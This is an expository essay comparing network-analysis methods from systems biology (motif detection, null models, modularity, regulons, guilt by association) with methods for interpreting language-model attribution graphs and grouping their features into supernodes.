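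The study, which Mahale preregistered, appeared in August. It varied seven choices, including the scoring method, the way of corrupting prompts and the measure of success. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven scoring methods crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent.

To measure disagreement between the statements, Mahale calculated the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different ones:

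*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*c*) (*n*(*c*) − 1) / (*N* (*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of combinations and *n*(*c*) is the number that give statement *c*. If seven of ten combinations gave one statement and three gave another, *F* would be 1 − (42 + 6)/90 = 0.47.

The statements differed in 73.2 percent of pairs. The most common one, at 41.1 percent, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next, at 28.5 percent, to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if at least a share 1 − α of the combinations support it, where α is the tolerated disagreement. Even a tolerance of 20 percent would require 80 percent support, about twice what the most common statement had.

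Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1 percent. Standardising the measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced it only to 59.4 percent.

The circuits did contain information. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the full statements differed in 27.5 percent of pairs, compared with 42.3 percent for random circuits. Without matching for size, the random circuits looked more consistent than the real ones, because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every attention head and MLP layer in the model and so always leads to the same statement. Large random circuits would therefore pass the filing criterion perfectly, so the criterion should also require that random circuits of the same size don't lead to the same statement.

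The 73.2 percent probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. A third of the usable circuits had only 10 edges, and average accuracy on the task ranged from 51 to 95 percent depending on circuit size. An accuracy of 51 percent is about what guessing between the two names would give, and few analysts would report a circuit that did so badly. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more always led to the same statement, but 10,000 edges is nearly a third of the model, which is too much to explain its behavior well. Between 20 and 2,000 edges, the statements still differed in 34 to 58 percent of same-size pairs, so the disagreement isn't limited to the smallest circuits.

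The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale has registered a replication on another model but not yet run it. The rates are for task circuits and can't be carried over to attribution graphs. An attribution graph needs no corrupted prompts and its edges are exact, so several of the seven choices don't arise. But it does require choosing a transcoder, which Mahale didn't have to consider.

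### Changing the transcoder

None of these studies of language models varied a transcoder. Parekh used publicly available transcoders without changing them, and the task circuits don't involve any. Results from Ameisen and colleagues suggest that varying the transcoder could have large effects. They found that features became narrower in larger transcoders and that a different design gave a very different graph for the Copenhagen prompt.

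Jaccard overlap is a poor measure here because it requires the graphs to share a list of nodes. If one transcoder has a "Texas" feature and another has separate features for Texan cities and Texan politics, the two graphs may share no edges in that area and still describe the same mechanism. A researcher can try to match features by their labels or by their directions in the model's activity, but the matching method is then another setting the analyst has to choose.

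Comparing conclusions, as Mahale did, would be easier. For the Dallas prompt, the conclusion might be that the model identifies Texas before it answers "Austin". A researcher could train five transcoders from different random starts and count how many of the graphs contain a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Repeating the count with ten paraphrases and nine pruning settings would give 450 graphs. The researcher should report the results separately for each source of variation, because a path that appears in 80 percent of the graphs might be missing from every graph made with one of the transcoders. Repeating the count on prompts about cities in other states would show whether the Texas path also appears where it shouldn't.

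## Counting recurring patterns against a null model

Once the edges of a large graph have proved stable, an analyst can summarise them by looking for recurring patterns. In the early 2000s, Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute proposed breaking gene networks down into motifs, small wiring patterns that occur more often than expected by chance. The expected frequency comes from a null model, a family of randomised graphs that lack the structure the analyst is looking for. Biologists have argued for two decades about which null model to use. The choice matters even more for attribution graphs, where an analyst using an unsuitable null model will find motifs in graphs with no structure beyond a direction of flow.

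### How biologists detect motifs

Three nodes can form 13 different connected patterns of directed edges. In the feed-forward loop, A regulates B, and both A and B regulate C. In a three-node cycle, A regulates B, B regulates C and C regulates A. Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, searched for such patterns as follows:

1. Go through every set of three connected nodes and count each of the 13 patterns.
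2. Make 1,000 randomised copies of the network, in which every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges.
3. Count the patterns in each copy.
4. For each pattern, calculate *Z* = (*N*_real − *N*_rand) / SD, where *N*_real is the count in the real network, and *N*_rand and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the counts in the copies.

A pattern counted as a motif if fewer than 1 percent of the randomized copies contained it at least as often as the real network did, and if it occurred at least four times in the real network with entirely different nodes.

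To randomise a network, a program picks two edges, such as U→V and X→Y, and swaps their targets to give U→Y and X→V, unless one of those edges already exists. It repeats this thousands of times. Each node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing edges, which matters because a hub like CRP will take part in many patterns however the rest of the network is wired.

| Network | Nodes | Edges | Feed-forward loops | Loops in randomised copies | *Z* |
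|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Yeast genes | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |

The feed-forward loop was the only three-node motif in the *E. coli* and yeast networks. The only four-node motif they shared was the bi-fan, in which two regulators both control the same two targets. *E. coli* had 203 bi-fans, against 47 ± 12 in the randomized copies. For four-node patterns, the copies also had to match the real network's three-node counts, so that a larger pattern wouldn't look significant just because it contained a common smaller one.

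These gene networks came from curated experiments and not from an algorithm like ARACNE, which deletes edges from triangles.

### How a feed-forward loop can filter brief signals

Suppose A activates B, and C needs both A and B. When a signal activates A, B starts to accumulate, but C stays off until there is enough B. If the signal ends before then, C never switches on. When a long signal ends, C loses A and switches off immediately. *Topological Generalizations of network motifs* calls this circuit a persistence detector.

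The length of signal that the loop ignores depends on how quickly B accumulates. If the cell makes B at a constant rate and loses a fraction α of it per minute, B approaches its maximum level *B*_max along an exponential curve. If C needs a level *K* of B, the delay is

*T* = (1/α) ln( 1 / (1 − *K*/*B*_max) )

For a protein whose level would halve every 60 minutes without new production, α is 0.0116 per minute. C switches on after 19 minutes if it needs 20 percent of the maximum, and after 60 minutes if it needs half.

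Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested the idea in living *E. coli* in 2003, using the genes for digesting the sugar arabinose. CRP activates the gene for a transcription factor called AraC, and CRP and AraC together activate the digestion genes, which makes a feed-forward loop. The researchers compared these genes with the lactose genes, which have no such loop because CRP doesn't regulate LacI. They linked a fluorescent protein to each system and changed the supply of cyclic AMP, which CRP needs to bind. Compared with the lactose genes, the arabinose genes responded late when cyclic AMP appeared but not when it disappeared, as the theory predicted.

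This is good evidence that one loop can filter signals in a real cell, but it doesn't show that the other loops in *E. coli* do the same. If either A or B were enough to activate C, C would switch on at once and switch off late, because leftover B would keep it active. If B repressed C instead of activating it, C could rise and then fall in a pulse.

### The dispute over what motifs show

Milo and colleagues found feed-forward loops in gene networks, the worm's nervous system and some electronic circuits, all of which process information. They suggested that motifs might define universal classes of networks and that the method might uncover the basic building blocks of most networks. Many later papers took a high *Z* as evidence that evolution had selected a pattern for its function.

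Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) objected in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* that randomising the edges removes the effects of distance as well as those of selection. Neurons that are close together are more likely to connect. If A connects to B and B connects to C, all three are probably near one another, so A is fairly likely to connect to C too. The randomised copies ignore distance, so they contain fewer triangles.

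To show this, they placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance. Nothing in the procedure favoured any pattern, yet all three of the worm motifs they looked for, including the feed-forward loop and the bi-fan, were significantly more common than in 2,000 randomised copies. They also grew networks by adding nodes that were more likely to connect to existing hubs. Feed-forward loops were significantly more common in these networks than in randomised copies when edges ran from older nodes to newer ones, but significantly rarer when each edge had a random direction.

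Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"* (2004). According to Stacey (2005), in *Motif Abundances in Protein Structure Networks*, they answered that such toy models also produce motifs that real networks lack. Two of the group, Itzkovitz and Alon, took this further in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. They showed that if only distance affects the connections, there should be three feed-forward loops for every three-node cycle, whereas the worm has about 22 for every cycle.

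That rules out the grid as a model of the worm, but it doesn't answer the general objection. Itzkovitz and Alon got closer to several of the worm's ratios by adding a strong preference for edges in one direction, which could reflect the flow of information from sensory neurons in the head to motor neurons. Such a preference is a feature of the whole layout and doesn't require selection for individual loops. But the model still had too few two-way connections, and it didn't fit the network of the worm's strongest connections. Itzkovitz and Alon took this as a sign that biological function had also shaped the wiring.

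Gene duplication is another possible source of motifs. When a cell copies a gene, the copy usually starts with the same regulators and, if it codes for a transcription factor, the same targets. If X regulates Z and both genes are duplicated, the two copies of X regulate both copies of Z, forming a bi-fan. *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles* reports that feed-forward loops join in only a few of the possible ways, and links this partly to duplication. But duplication can't easily explain all feed-forward loops, since Milo and colleagues found them in gene systems with no common ancestry.

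Direct evidence of selection has been hard to find. *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs* compared different organisms and found that genes in a motif were about as likely to occur together as genes in patterns that were not unusually common. *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* adds that selection could preserve each edge of a loop for a separate reason, even if the loop as a whole gave no advantage.

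Konagurthu and Lesk (2008) even dispute the counts. In *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, they report that common patterns are about as frequent in several large biological networks as in the corresponding random ones. This is hard to reconcile with a *Z* of 10 or 14, unless the groups counted patterns or built their random networks differently.

The choice of null model can have effects that large. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* applied the standard test to random networks that contained no motifs. The test found almost none when its null model matched the process that generated the networks, but found false ones when the two differed. *Optimized Null Model for Protein Structure Networks* examined 29 patterns in networks of contacts within proteins. Nearly all the patterns looked unusual when compared with null models that ignored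 geometry, but only 5 to 11, depending on the protein, looked unusual when compared with a three-dimensional geometric model.

### Wiring and function

A motif's wiring may not be enough to determine what it does, even if the motif is more common than a good null model predicts. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, simulated the bi-fan with about 30 differential equations, using several arrangements of activation and repression based on examples in yeast. In two versions, both regulators activated the target genes, but one version had a target that needed both regulators and the other had a target that needed only one. These two versions had identical wiring diagrams but responded in opposite ways to some inputs. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

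In *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (2015), Payne and Wagner checked every three-gene circuit in a model where each gene is either on or off. Each gene's rule specifies its next state for all eight combinations of on and off. Three genes therefore need 24 yes-or-no entries, which gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, circuits. Payne and Wagner started each circuit in all eight states and recorded where it settled. They defined a function as one or more pairs of a starting state and the steady state it leads to. The circuits had 104 different wirings. The three-node cycle had the fewest functions, at 12, while the feed-forward loop had 64 and the fully connected circuit had 28,990. More than three-quarters of the functions were possible with more than one wiring.

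This definition of function leaves out timing, which the filtering experiment measured. By the same definition, three genes with no connections also have 64 functions. The study is therefore strong evidence that wiring doesn't determine which genes end up on, but weak evidence about filtering. In *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, Ahnert and Fink (2016) studied the same 104 wirings with broader measures, such as the variety of repeating cycles a circuit can settle into, and concluded that structure does determine some fundamental properties of the dynamics.

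Interpretability researchers have information that these biologists lacked. An attribution graph gives the sign and size of every edge, and the transcoder gives every feature's threshold. In the earlier invented example, the feature for saying "Austin" switches off without its "Texas" input. Without the "say a capital" input, it would still receive 1.3, which is above its threshold of 1, so it would stay on. The feature therefore doesn't need both inputs, which a diagram of the edges alone could not show. This arithmetic applies to the replacement model, so researchers still need to perturb the real model to test the function there.

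### The claim that biological networks are scale-free

Motif research developed alongside a broader claim that many natural networks are scale-free. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with *k* edges falls as a power law, *k*^(−γ), where γ is often between 2 and 3. If γ is 2.5, hubs with 100 edges are about 316 times rarer than nodes with 10. Milo and colleagues described many natural networks as scale-free. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues disagreed with them about motifs but accepted this claim for gene networks.

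Researchers often supported the claim that networks are scale-free by plotting the degree distribution on logarithmic axes and seeing a roughly straight line. Other distributions can look nearly straight too, especially in a small network. Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested the claim more strictly in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), using nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology and other fields. They fitted a power law to each network, checked whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution. Only about 4 percent of the networks, including a few biological ones, met their strictest criteria. For most networks, the log-normal fitted at least as well as the power law.

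Gene networks still have hubs. Motif detection doesn't depend on the power law, because the randomised copies keep each node's actual degree. An interpretability researcher who finds a few highly connected features should likewise report their degrees. A straight-looking log-log plot of a pruned graph's degree distribution would be particularly weak evidence for a power law, since pruning has already removed most of the edges.

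### Why every triangle in an attribution graph is a feed-forward loop

Every triangle of connected nodes in an attribution graph is a feed-forward loop, in which one node affects a second and both affect a third. This is because influence runs from the prompt towards the output and never returns to a node it has passed through.

Suppose a graph has 100 nodes in a fixed order, and each earlier node has a 0.1 probability of connecting to each later one. The graph has no structure apart from its direction. Each of the 161,700 possible sets of three nodes forms a triangle with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, so the graph contains about 162 triangles on average, all of which are feed-forward loops.

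Suppose an analyst builds a null model by giving each edge a random direction. Three edges can point in eight ways, of which six make a feedforward loop and two make a cycle. The null model therefore predicts 121 loops and 40 cycles. The standard deviation is 5.5, so the real count of loops has a *Z* of about 7, and the analyst would report strong enrichment in a graph that was random by construction.

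| Null model | Expected loops | Expected cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 121 | 40 |
| Degrees kept, order ignored | about 140 | about 12 |
| Order and edge probability kept | 162 | 0 |

The standard biological method, which keeps each node's degrees, only partly solves the problem. Early nodes have mostly outgoing edges and late nodes mostly incoming ones, so the degrees contain only some of the information about the order. They contain more in *E. coli*, where most genes regulate nothing and so can't be part of a cycle. A review published with *Buffered Qualitative Stability explains the robustness and evolvability of transcriptional networks* notes that Alon's group found the apparent lack of cycles in *E. coli* was not significant once they kept the degrees. Most features in an attribution graph have both incoming and outgoing edges, so the order matters more there.

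The false enrichment also grows with the graph. With random directions and *T* triangles, *Z* is about √(*T*/3), so 2,000 triangles would give a *Z* of 26 without any other structure. To compare networks of different sizes, analysts often divide each *Z* by the square root of the sum of the squared *Z* values for all the patterns, as Vieira, Silva and Ribeiro (2025) do in *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-Based Motif Estimation*. This adjusts for size but doesn't remove errors caused by a bad null model.

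### A forum analysis of 99 attribution graphs

A 2026 forum post shows how this can go wrong. Its writer ran motif detection on 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data. The forum automatically rejected the post under a rule against text that relies on a language model. The post usefully illustrates the method but shouldn't count as evidence about how language models work.

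The post reports that feed-forward loops were enriched in all 99 graphs, with a mean *Z* of 25.7. It describes a null model that keeps every node's degrees and allows edges only from earlier layers to later ones. This null model would be sensible, but two of the post's other results are impossible under it.

Five patterns with two-way edges were depleted, with mean *Z* scores between −15 and −17. If edges could only run forward, neither the real graph nor any randomised copy could contain a two-way edge. The difference in counts and the standard deviation would both be zero, so *Z* would be undefined. A score of −15 means that the copies contained many two-way edges, so their edges can't all have pointed forward.

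The other is that open chains, in which A affects B and B affects C but A and C have no edge, were also enriched, with a mean *Z* of 19.8. A node with three incoming and four outgoing edges is in the middle of 3 × 4 = 12 two-step routes, so keeping every node's degrees fixes the total number of routes. In a graph without cycles, each route is either an open chain or part of exactly one feed-forward loop. A graph with 50 more loops than average must therefore have 50 fewer open chains, so the two patterns can't both be enriched.

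The post's loop scores may therefore reflect little more than the fact that attribution graphs have a direction. One of its examples, a graph of a refusal, has 69 nodes and 876 edges, or 37 percent of the possible forward pairs. A random ordered graph of that density would have about 2,700 feed-forward loops. Scoring that random graph against copies with randomised edge directions would give a *Z* of about 30, compared with the post's score of 19 for the real graph.

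The writer also suggests that these loops might resemble the filters in *E. coli*, but leaves the question open. The resemblance is limited because a feature in an attribution graph has only one activation at each token position, so there is no brief signal to filter out. A feature could still require input through two paths, but the analyst can check that from the weights and threshold without counting loops.

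### A better null model

A null model for attribution graphs should preserve the constraints that come from the model's architecture. At a minimum, these are the layers, the token positions and each node's degrees. The biologists' edge exchange needs only a small change:

1. Sort the nodes into groups that share a type, a layer and a token position.
2. Pick two edges, U→V and X→Y, whose targets V and Y are in the same group.
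3. Exchange the targets to give U→Y and X→V, unless one of those edges already exists.
4. Repeat many times, count the loops, and start again until there are 1,000 randomised copies.

Because V and Y have the same layer and position, the new edges still run forward. The exchange also preserves the number of edges between any two groups, so it controls for clustering by token, the attribution-graph counterpart of the worm's spatial clustering. Only attention carries influence between tokens, so edges may cluster this way for reasons unrelated to a particular mechanism.

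A heavily pruned graph may have too few nodes for this method. In the acronym example, pruning at the default threshold left only 55 nodes, while 18 layers and ten tokens give 180 combinations of layer and position. Most of these groups would contain one node or none, so few exchanges would be possible. The analyst could use a less pruned graph or combine neighbouring layers. If layers are combined, the program must also check that each new edge runs forward. The report should state how many edges moved, because if only 5 percent did, the copies are almost identical to the original and a lack of enrichment is uninformative.

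The counts also depend on the pruning threshold. A loop with edge weights of 2.0 counts the same as one with weights just above the cutoff. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds would show whether an apparent motif consists mainly of weak edges.

Features that split in larger transcoders cause a problem much like gene duplication. If one transcoder has a single "Texas" feature and a larger one has two with nearly the same inputs and outputs, a loop that contained the original may become two loops. If two connected features each split in two, the four resulting features can form a bi-fan. Exchanging edges preserves each feature's number of edges but not the similarity between split features' connections, so these patterns may look enriched. Merging near-duplicate features before counting would help, although deciding which ones to merge is a separate problem.

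### Randomly initialised models as controls

Randomising a graph's edges doesn't show whether a pattern results from anything the model learned. Researchers can test that by applying the whole method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for testing so many areas at once.

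The paper describes a similar demonstration using BERT, a language model, with random weights. The demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews to look for model activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. Many correlations were statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests. A simple classifier trained on the random model's activity also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the false correlations, but it doesn't address the harder problem of effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. The paper also cites work that found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers, so readable node labels don't rule this problem out.

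For motifs in attribution graphs, a researcher would randomise the weights of a model with the same architecture, train a new transcoder on it, make graphs for the same prompts and output tokens, and count loops against the same null model. If loops are enriched by a similar amount in the trained and random models, the likely cause is the architecture or the transcoder. If enrichment is greater in the trained model, training is a more plausible explanation. The graphs should have similar numbers of nodes and edges because *Z* depends on graph size.

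*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests less drastic controls, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. The partly trained version is particularly useful because it can show whether a pattern appears before or after the model learns the task. If loops through "Texas" are just as enriched before the model can name state capitals, their abundance doesn't explain how it answers "Austin". If the enrichment appears along with the ability, a researcher has a reason to suppress the middle features of those loops and see whether the answer changes.

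## Summarising thousands of nodes as modules

Motifs describe a network three or four nodes at a time, so they don't make a graph of thousands of nodes much easier to read. Biologists therefore sort the nodes into modules as well, groups they treat as single units. Interpretability researchers do the same with features and call the groups supernodes. A bad grouping is hard to notice, because a supernode labelled "Texas" looks just as convincing if half its features have little to do with Texas.

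### Grouping by density of connections

One way to find modules is to look for groups with many edges inside them and few between them. The usual score for such a division is modularity. For a network with *E* edges, ignoring their direction,

*Q* = Σ [ *e*(*c*)/*E* − (*d*(*c*)/2*E*)² ]

where the sum covers all the groups, *e*(*c*) is the number of edges inside group *c*, and *d*(*c*) is the total number of edge ends at its nodes. The first term is the share of edges that fall inside the group. The second is the share that would fall there if the edges connected at random and each node kept its number of edges. An algorithm then searches for the division with the highest *Q*.

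That division can be plainly wrong. A ring of 30 triangles, with a single edge joining each triangle to the next, has 120 edges and 30 obvious modules.

| Division of the ring | *Q* |
|---|---|
| 30 single triangles | 0.717 |
| 15 groups of two neighbouring triangles | 0.808 |
| 10 groups of three neighbouring triangles | 0.817 |

The obvious division has the lowest score of the three because of modularity's resolution limit. Merging two groups that share one edge raises *Q* whenever *d*(1) × *d*(2) is less than 2*E*, so the smallest module the method can detect depends on the size of the whole network. RegulonDB's *E. coli* network has 5,446 edges, so 2*E* is 10,892. Suppose it contained two groups of ten genes, each with every pair of its genes connected and ten edges to the outside. Each group would have 100 edge ends, and 100 × 100 is less than 10,892, so a single edge between the groups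 would be enough to merge them.

A second problem is that a network typically has an exponential number of different high-scoring divisions and no clear best one (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009, *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*). For example, there are 4,610 ways to divide the ring into twos and threes, and they all score between 0.808 and 0.817. Two algorithms can therefore both find high-scoring divisions and still disagree about which nodes belong together. Good and colleagues also found that the highest possible *Q* depends strongly on the network's size and number of modules, so a higher *Q* doesn't show that one network is more modular than another.

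A high *Q* is also weak evidence that a network has modules at all. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* explains that the formula compares each edge with its probability in a random network. But the algorithm picks the best of an enormous number of divisions, and some of those will contain groups that look dense by chance even in a random network.

Grouping features into supernodes by density can also hide the steps that the graph is supposed to show. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas have strong edges to features for Texas, which have strong edges to features for saying "Austin". A method that looks for dense connections may put all of these in one supernode.

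### Grouping by shared behaviour

Co-expression modules are groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together. The best-known method for finding them is weighted gene co-expression network analysis, or WGCNA. It calculates the correlation between every pair of genes and raises it to a power, which brings weak correlations close to zero. With a power of 6, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.53 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.016. The method then joins the most closely linked genes step by step into a tree, and cuts the tree into branches, which are the modules. Bajpe and colleagues used a different algorithm with a similar aim to find the 115 groups in *E. coli*.

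Genes can belong to the same co-expression module without affecting one another. For example, *lacZ* and *lacY* share regulators, which can produce a false edge between them. The shared regulators are also a good reason to put the two genes in one module, since the genes play related roles.

### Grouping by shared regulator

A transcription factor's regulon is the set of genes it controls. SCENIC, which Stein Aerts's group published in 2017, builds regulons from single-cell data. It uses GENIE3 or a similar algorithm to propose targets for each transcription factor, then discards targets without a suitable binding sequence nearby. It ranks the genes in each cell by activity and scores each regulon by how strongly its genes concentrate near the top.

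VIPER, a 2016 method from the group that developed ARACNE, usually starts from an ARACNE network. It ranks genes by how much their activity differs from that in reference samples, and accounts for whether a transcription factor activates or represses each of its targets.

Scoring a regulator from its targets can reveal changes that its own RNA doesn't show, such as the effect of lactose on LacI. Suppose the three *lac* genes rise by 3, 2.5 and 2 units after lactose arrives. Because LacI represses all three, a simple signed average gives its activity as −2.5, which correctly shows that LacI has stopped repressing them.

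But if lactose is already present, the same three genes also rise when glucose runs out and CRP binds. A score based only on these targets can't distinguish the two causes. CRP's own score is more reliable because CRP has hundreds of other targets. Averaging over many targets also reduces the effect of a few wrong edges in the network, though it doesn't help if the algorithm consistently assigns one regulator's targets to another.

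### Naming a module and guilt by association

To decide what a module does, biologists usually look up its members in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and name the module after a function that many of them share. They may then assign that function to members that nobody has studied, an inference known as guilt by association. Wolfe, Kohane and Butte (2005) supported this inference in *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks*.

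Later work was much less favourable. *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2011) showed that researchers can predict gene function well from data with no information about which genes interact with each other. Some genes have many recorded functions, so an algorithm that always guesses those genes will often be right. *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* (Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues, 2012) calls such predictions generic, because a gene with many functions is more likely to have any given function.

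In *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule in Gene Networks*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2012) asked which edges carry the information about function. They hid the known functions of some genes, tried to recover them from the genes' neighbours, and scored the resulting ranking by its average precision:

AP = (1/*k*) Σ *i*/*r*(*i*)

where *k* is the number of genes with the function and *r*(*i*) is the rank of the *i*th one found. If two genes have the function and the algorithm ranks them first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

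Just 23 edges among 45 genes could match the average score for a mouse network with 4.5 million edges. These edges join the pairs of genes that share the most functions, and not all of them exist in a real network. The result therefore shows that very few edges can be enough for a good score, but it doesn't mean that the other edges are worthless.

In a more direct experiment on yeast, they removed each of 72,481 edges in turn and measured the effect on 1,746 functions. On average, the most important edge accounted for 39 percent of a function's score, or 24 percent when they capped extreme cases. The genes that make polysaccharides, for example, had 27 edges among themselves and more than 1,200 to other genes, but most of the information about their shared function came from a single edge. Protein complexes were the main exception, because their members nearly all connect to one another,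 so no single edge matters much.

Some evaluations now control for part of this problem. *State of the interactomes* compares guilt by association with a baseline that ranks genes only by their number of edges. Supernode labels could use a similar baseline, because in a graph for a prompt about cities, a label as broad as "location" will seem to fit many groups of features. A label is informative only if it fits its own group better than it fits other groups in the same graph.

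### The DREAM module challenge

*Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* (Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues, 2019) describes a public contest for finding modules, with more than 400 participants. The organisers supplied six human gene and protein networks with the gene names removed, so the teams had only the connections. Each team had to divide each network into separate modules of 3 to 100 genes.

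There is no list of correct modules to score against, so the organisers used 180 genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to a disease or another trait. These studies had not been used to build the networks. A module earned a point if its genes were significantly linked to at least one trait. The organisers kept some of the studies for a final round in which each team could submit only once, so no team could tune its method to them.

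Of the 42 methods that worked on one network at a time, the top five scored between 55 and 60, and the rest scored 50 or less. The top five included four different types of method. The winner measured distance between genes by how a signal would spread through the network. The runner-up maximised modularity but added a setting that controls module size, so modularity can work well when the analyst adjusts for the resolution limit. Across all the methods, though, modularity correlated with the contest score at only 0.45, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. WGCNA was not competitive, and Choobdar and colleagues suggest that this is because its clustering method was not designed for networks.

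Neither the number nor the average size of a method's modules predicted its score. *Adapting Community Detection Algorithms for Disease Module Identification in Heterogeneous Biological Networks*, a later study with the same data, looked for small, compact modules and found 50 percent more disease-related ones than traditional approaches did. Module size may therefore matter for a particular algorithm, even though it didn't predict which entries scored well.

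Several methods agreed well on only 46 percent of the trait-linked modules in a given network. Since the other modules were also linked to traits, much of the disagreement probably comes from methods finding different real groupings. Choobdar and colleagues recommend using several types of method and keeping their modules separate. A consensus beat the best single method only when it combined more than 20 methods.

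One of the consensus modules had 25 genes and was linked to height. In a study published after the contest, 28 percent of those genes had protein-changing variants linked to height. Few modules are tested this way, because most published studies use one clustering method and then look up the genes' known functions.

### How analysts form supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic form supernodes by hand. In the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode.

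They group features that respond to similar text, promote similar outputs or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They tried automatic clustering, using either the graph's edges or the directions in which features write to the model, but found that no automated method covered all the groupings they needed.

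This flexibility makes sense because a feature can have several meanings, only one of which matters on a given prompt. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. But an analyst who groups features to illustrate a claim can't cite the resulting diagram as evidence for it. The researchers did not measure how coherent their supernodes are or how much the final diagrams explain, and left readers to judge the groupings.

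### When the label is wrong

Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their labels for the addition prompt 36 + 59, because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based only on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had thought one feature meant that a sum ends in 5, because of what came after it in the examples, but it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

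The difference matters because a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" is an intermediate step. A single feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and becomes active when their total exceeds a threshold, and it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so their two totals add up to the same amount as before, and at least one must also exceed the threshold, although neither sum is 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that works like a lookup table, and the wrong label would have removed that step from the diagram.

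Labels can also hide differences between prompts. No single feature was active on all twelve "during" prompts, so two graphs could each have a "say during" supernode with different members. A matching label is therefore not enough to show that two prompts share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues say that such differences make it hard to study whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to another.

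### Automatic grouping

Fully annotating an attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. Their method uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. For each feature in a pruned graph of Gemma-2-2B, GPT-5 mini reads five examples of text that activate the feature and writes a short description. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups. This costs about 3 to 61 cents per graph.

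On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, so they had a causal role as well as plausible labels.

The 97 percent is still optimistic, because GPT-5 mini also saw the original prompt and the model's three most likely answers. Anyone who reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas" and "Austin" can guess that there should be a group called "Texas". The instructions require group names to come from the feature descriptions, but a fairer test would withhold the prompt.

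Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with ones made by people on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of each supernode and had to pick its one true member from a list of ten features. It then had to pick, from ten texts, the five that activate the supernode's members.

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
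| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Automatic, on 20 arithmetic graphs | 87% | 70% |

The automatic method has an advantage on the first test because it groups features by their written descriptions, and the test questions are about those same descriptions. It does about as well as people on the texts.

The arithmetic row shows the limits of both tests. Across about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to particular digits or symbols in the prompt, and many of the others referred to saying a number. The groups were coherent but missed the parallel paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum, which researchers had already found by hand. Modularity and disease were also weakly linked in the DREAM contest. In both cases, a good internal score is weak evidence that the groups explain anything.

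Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group nodes by what they do, which is closer to grouping genes by shared regulator. They use the model's own neurons and give each one two profiles. The input profile records how much of its activation comes from each token of the prompt, and the output profile records how much it contributes to each candidate answer. If *a* is the similarity of two neurons' input profiles and *c* the similarity of their output profiles, the combined similarity on a prompt is

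*s* = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

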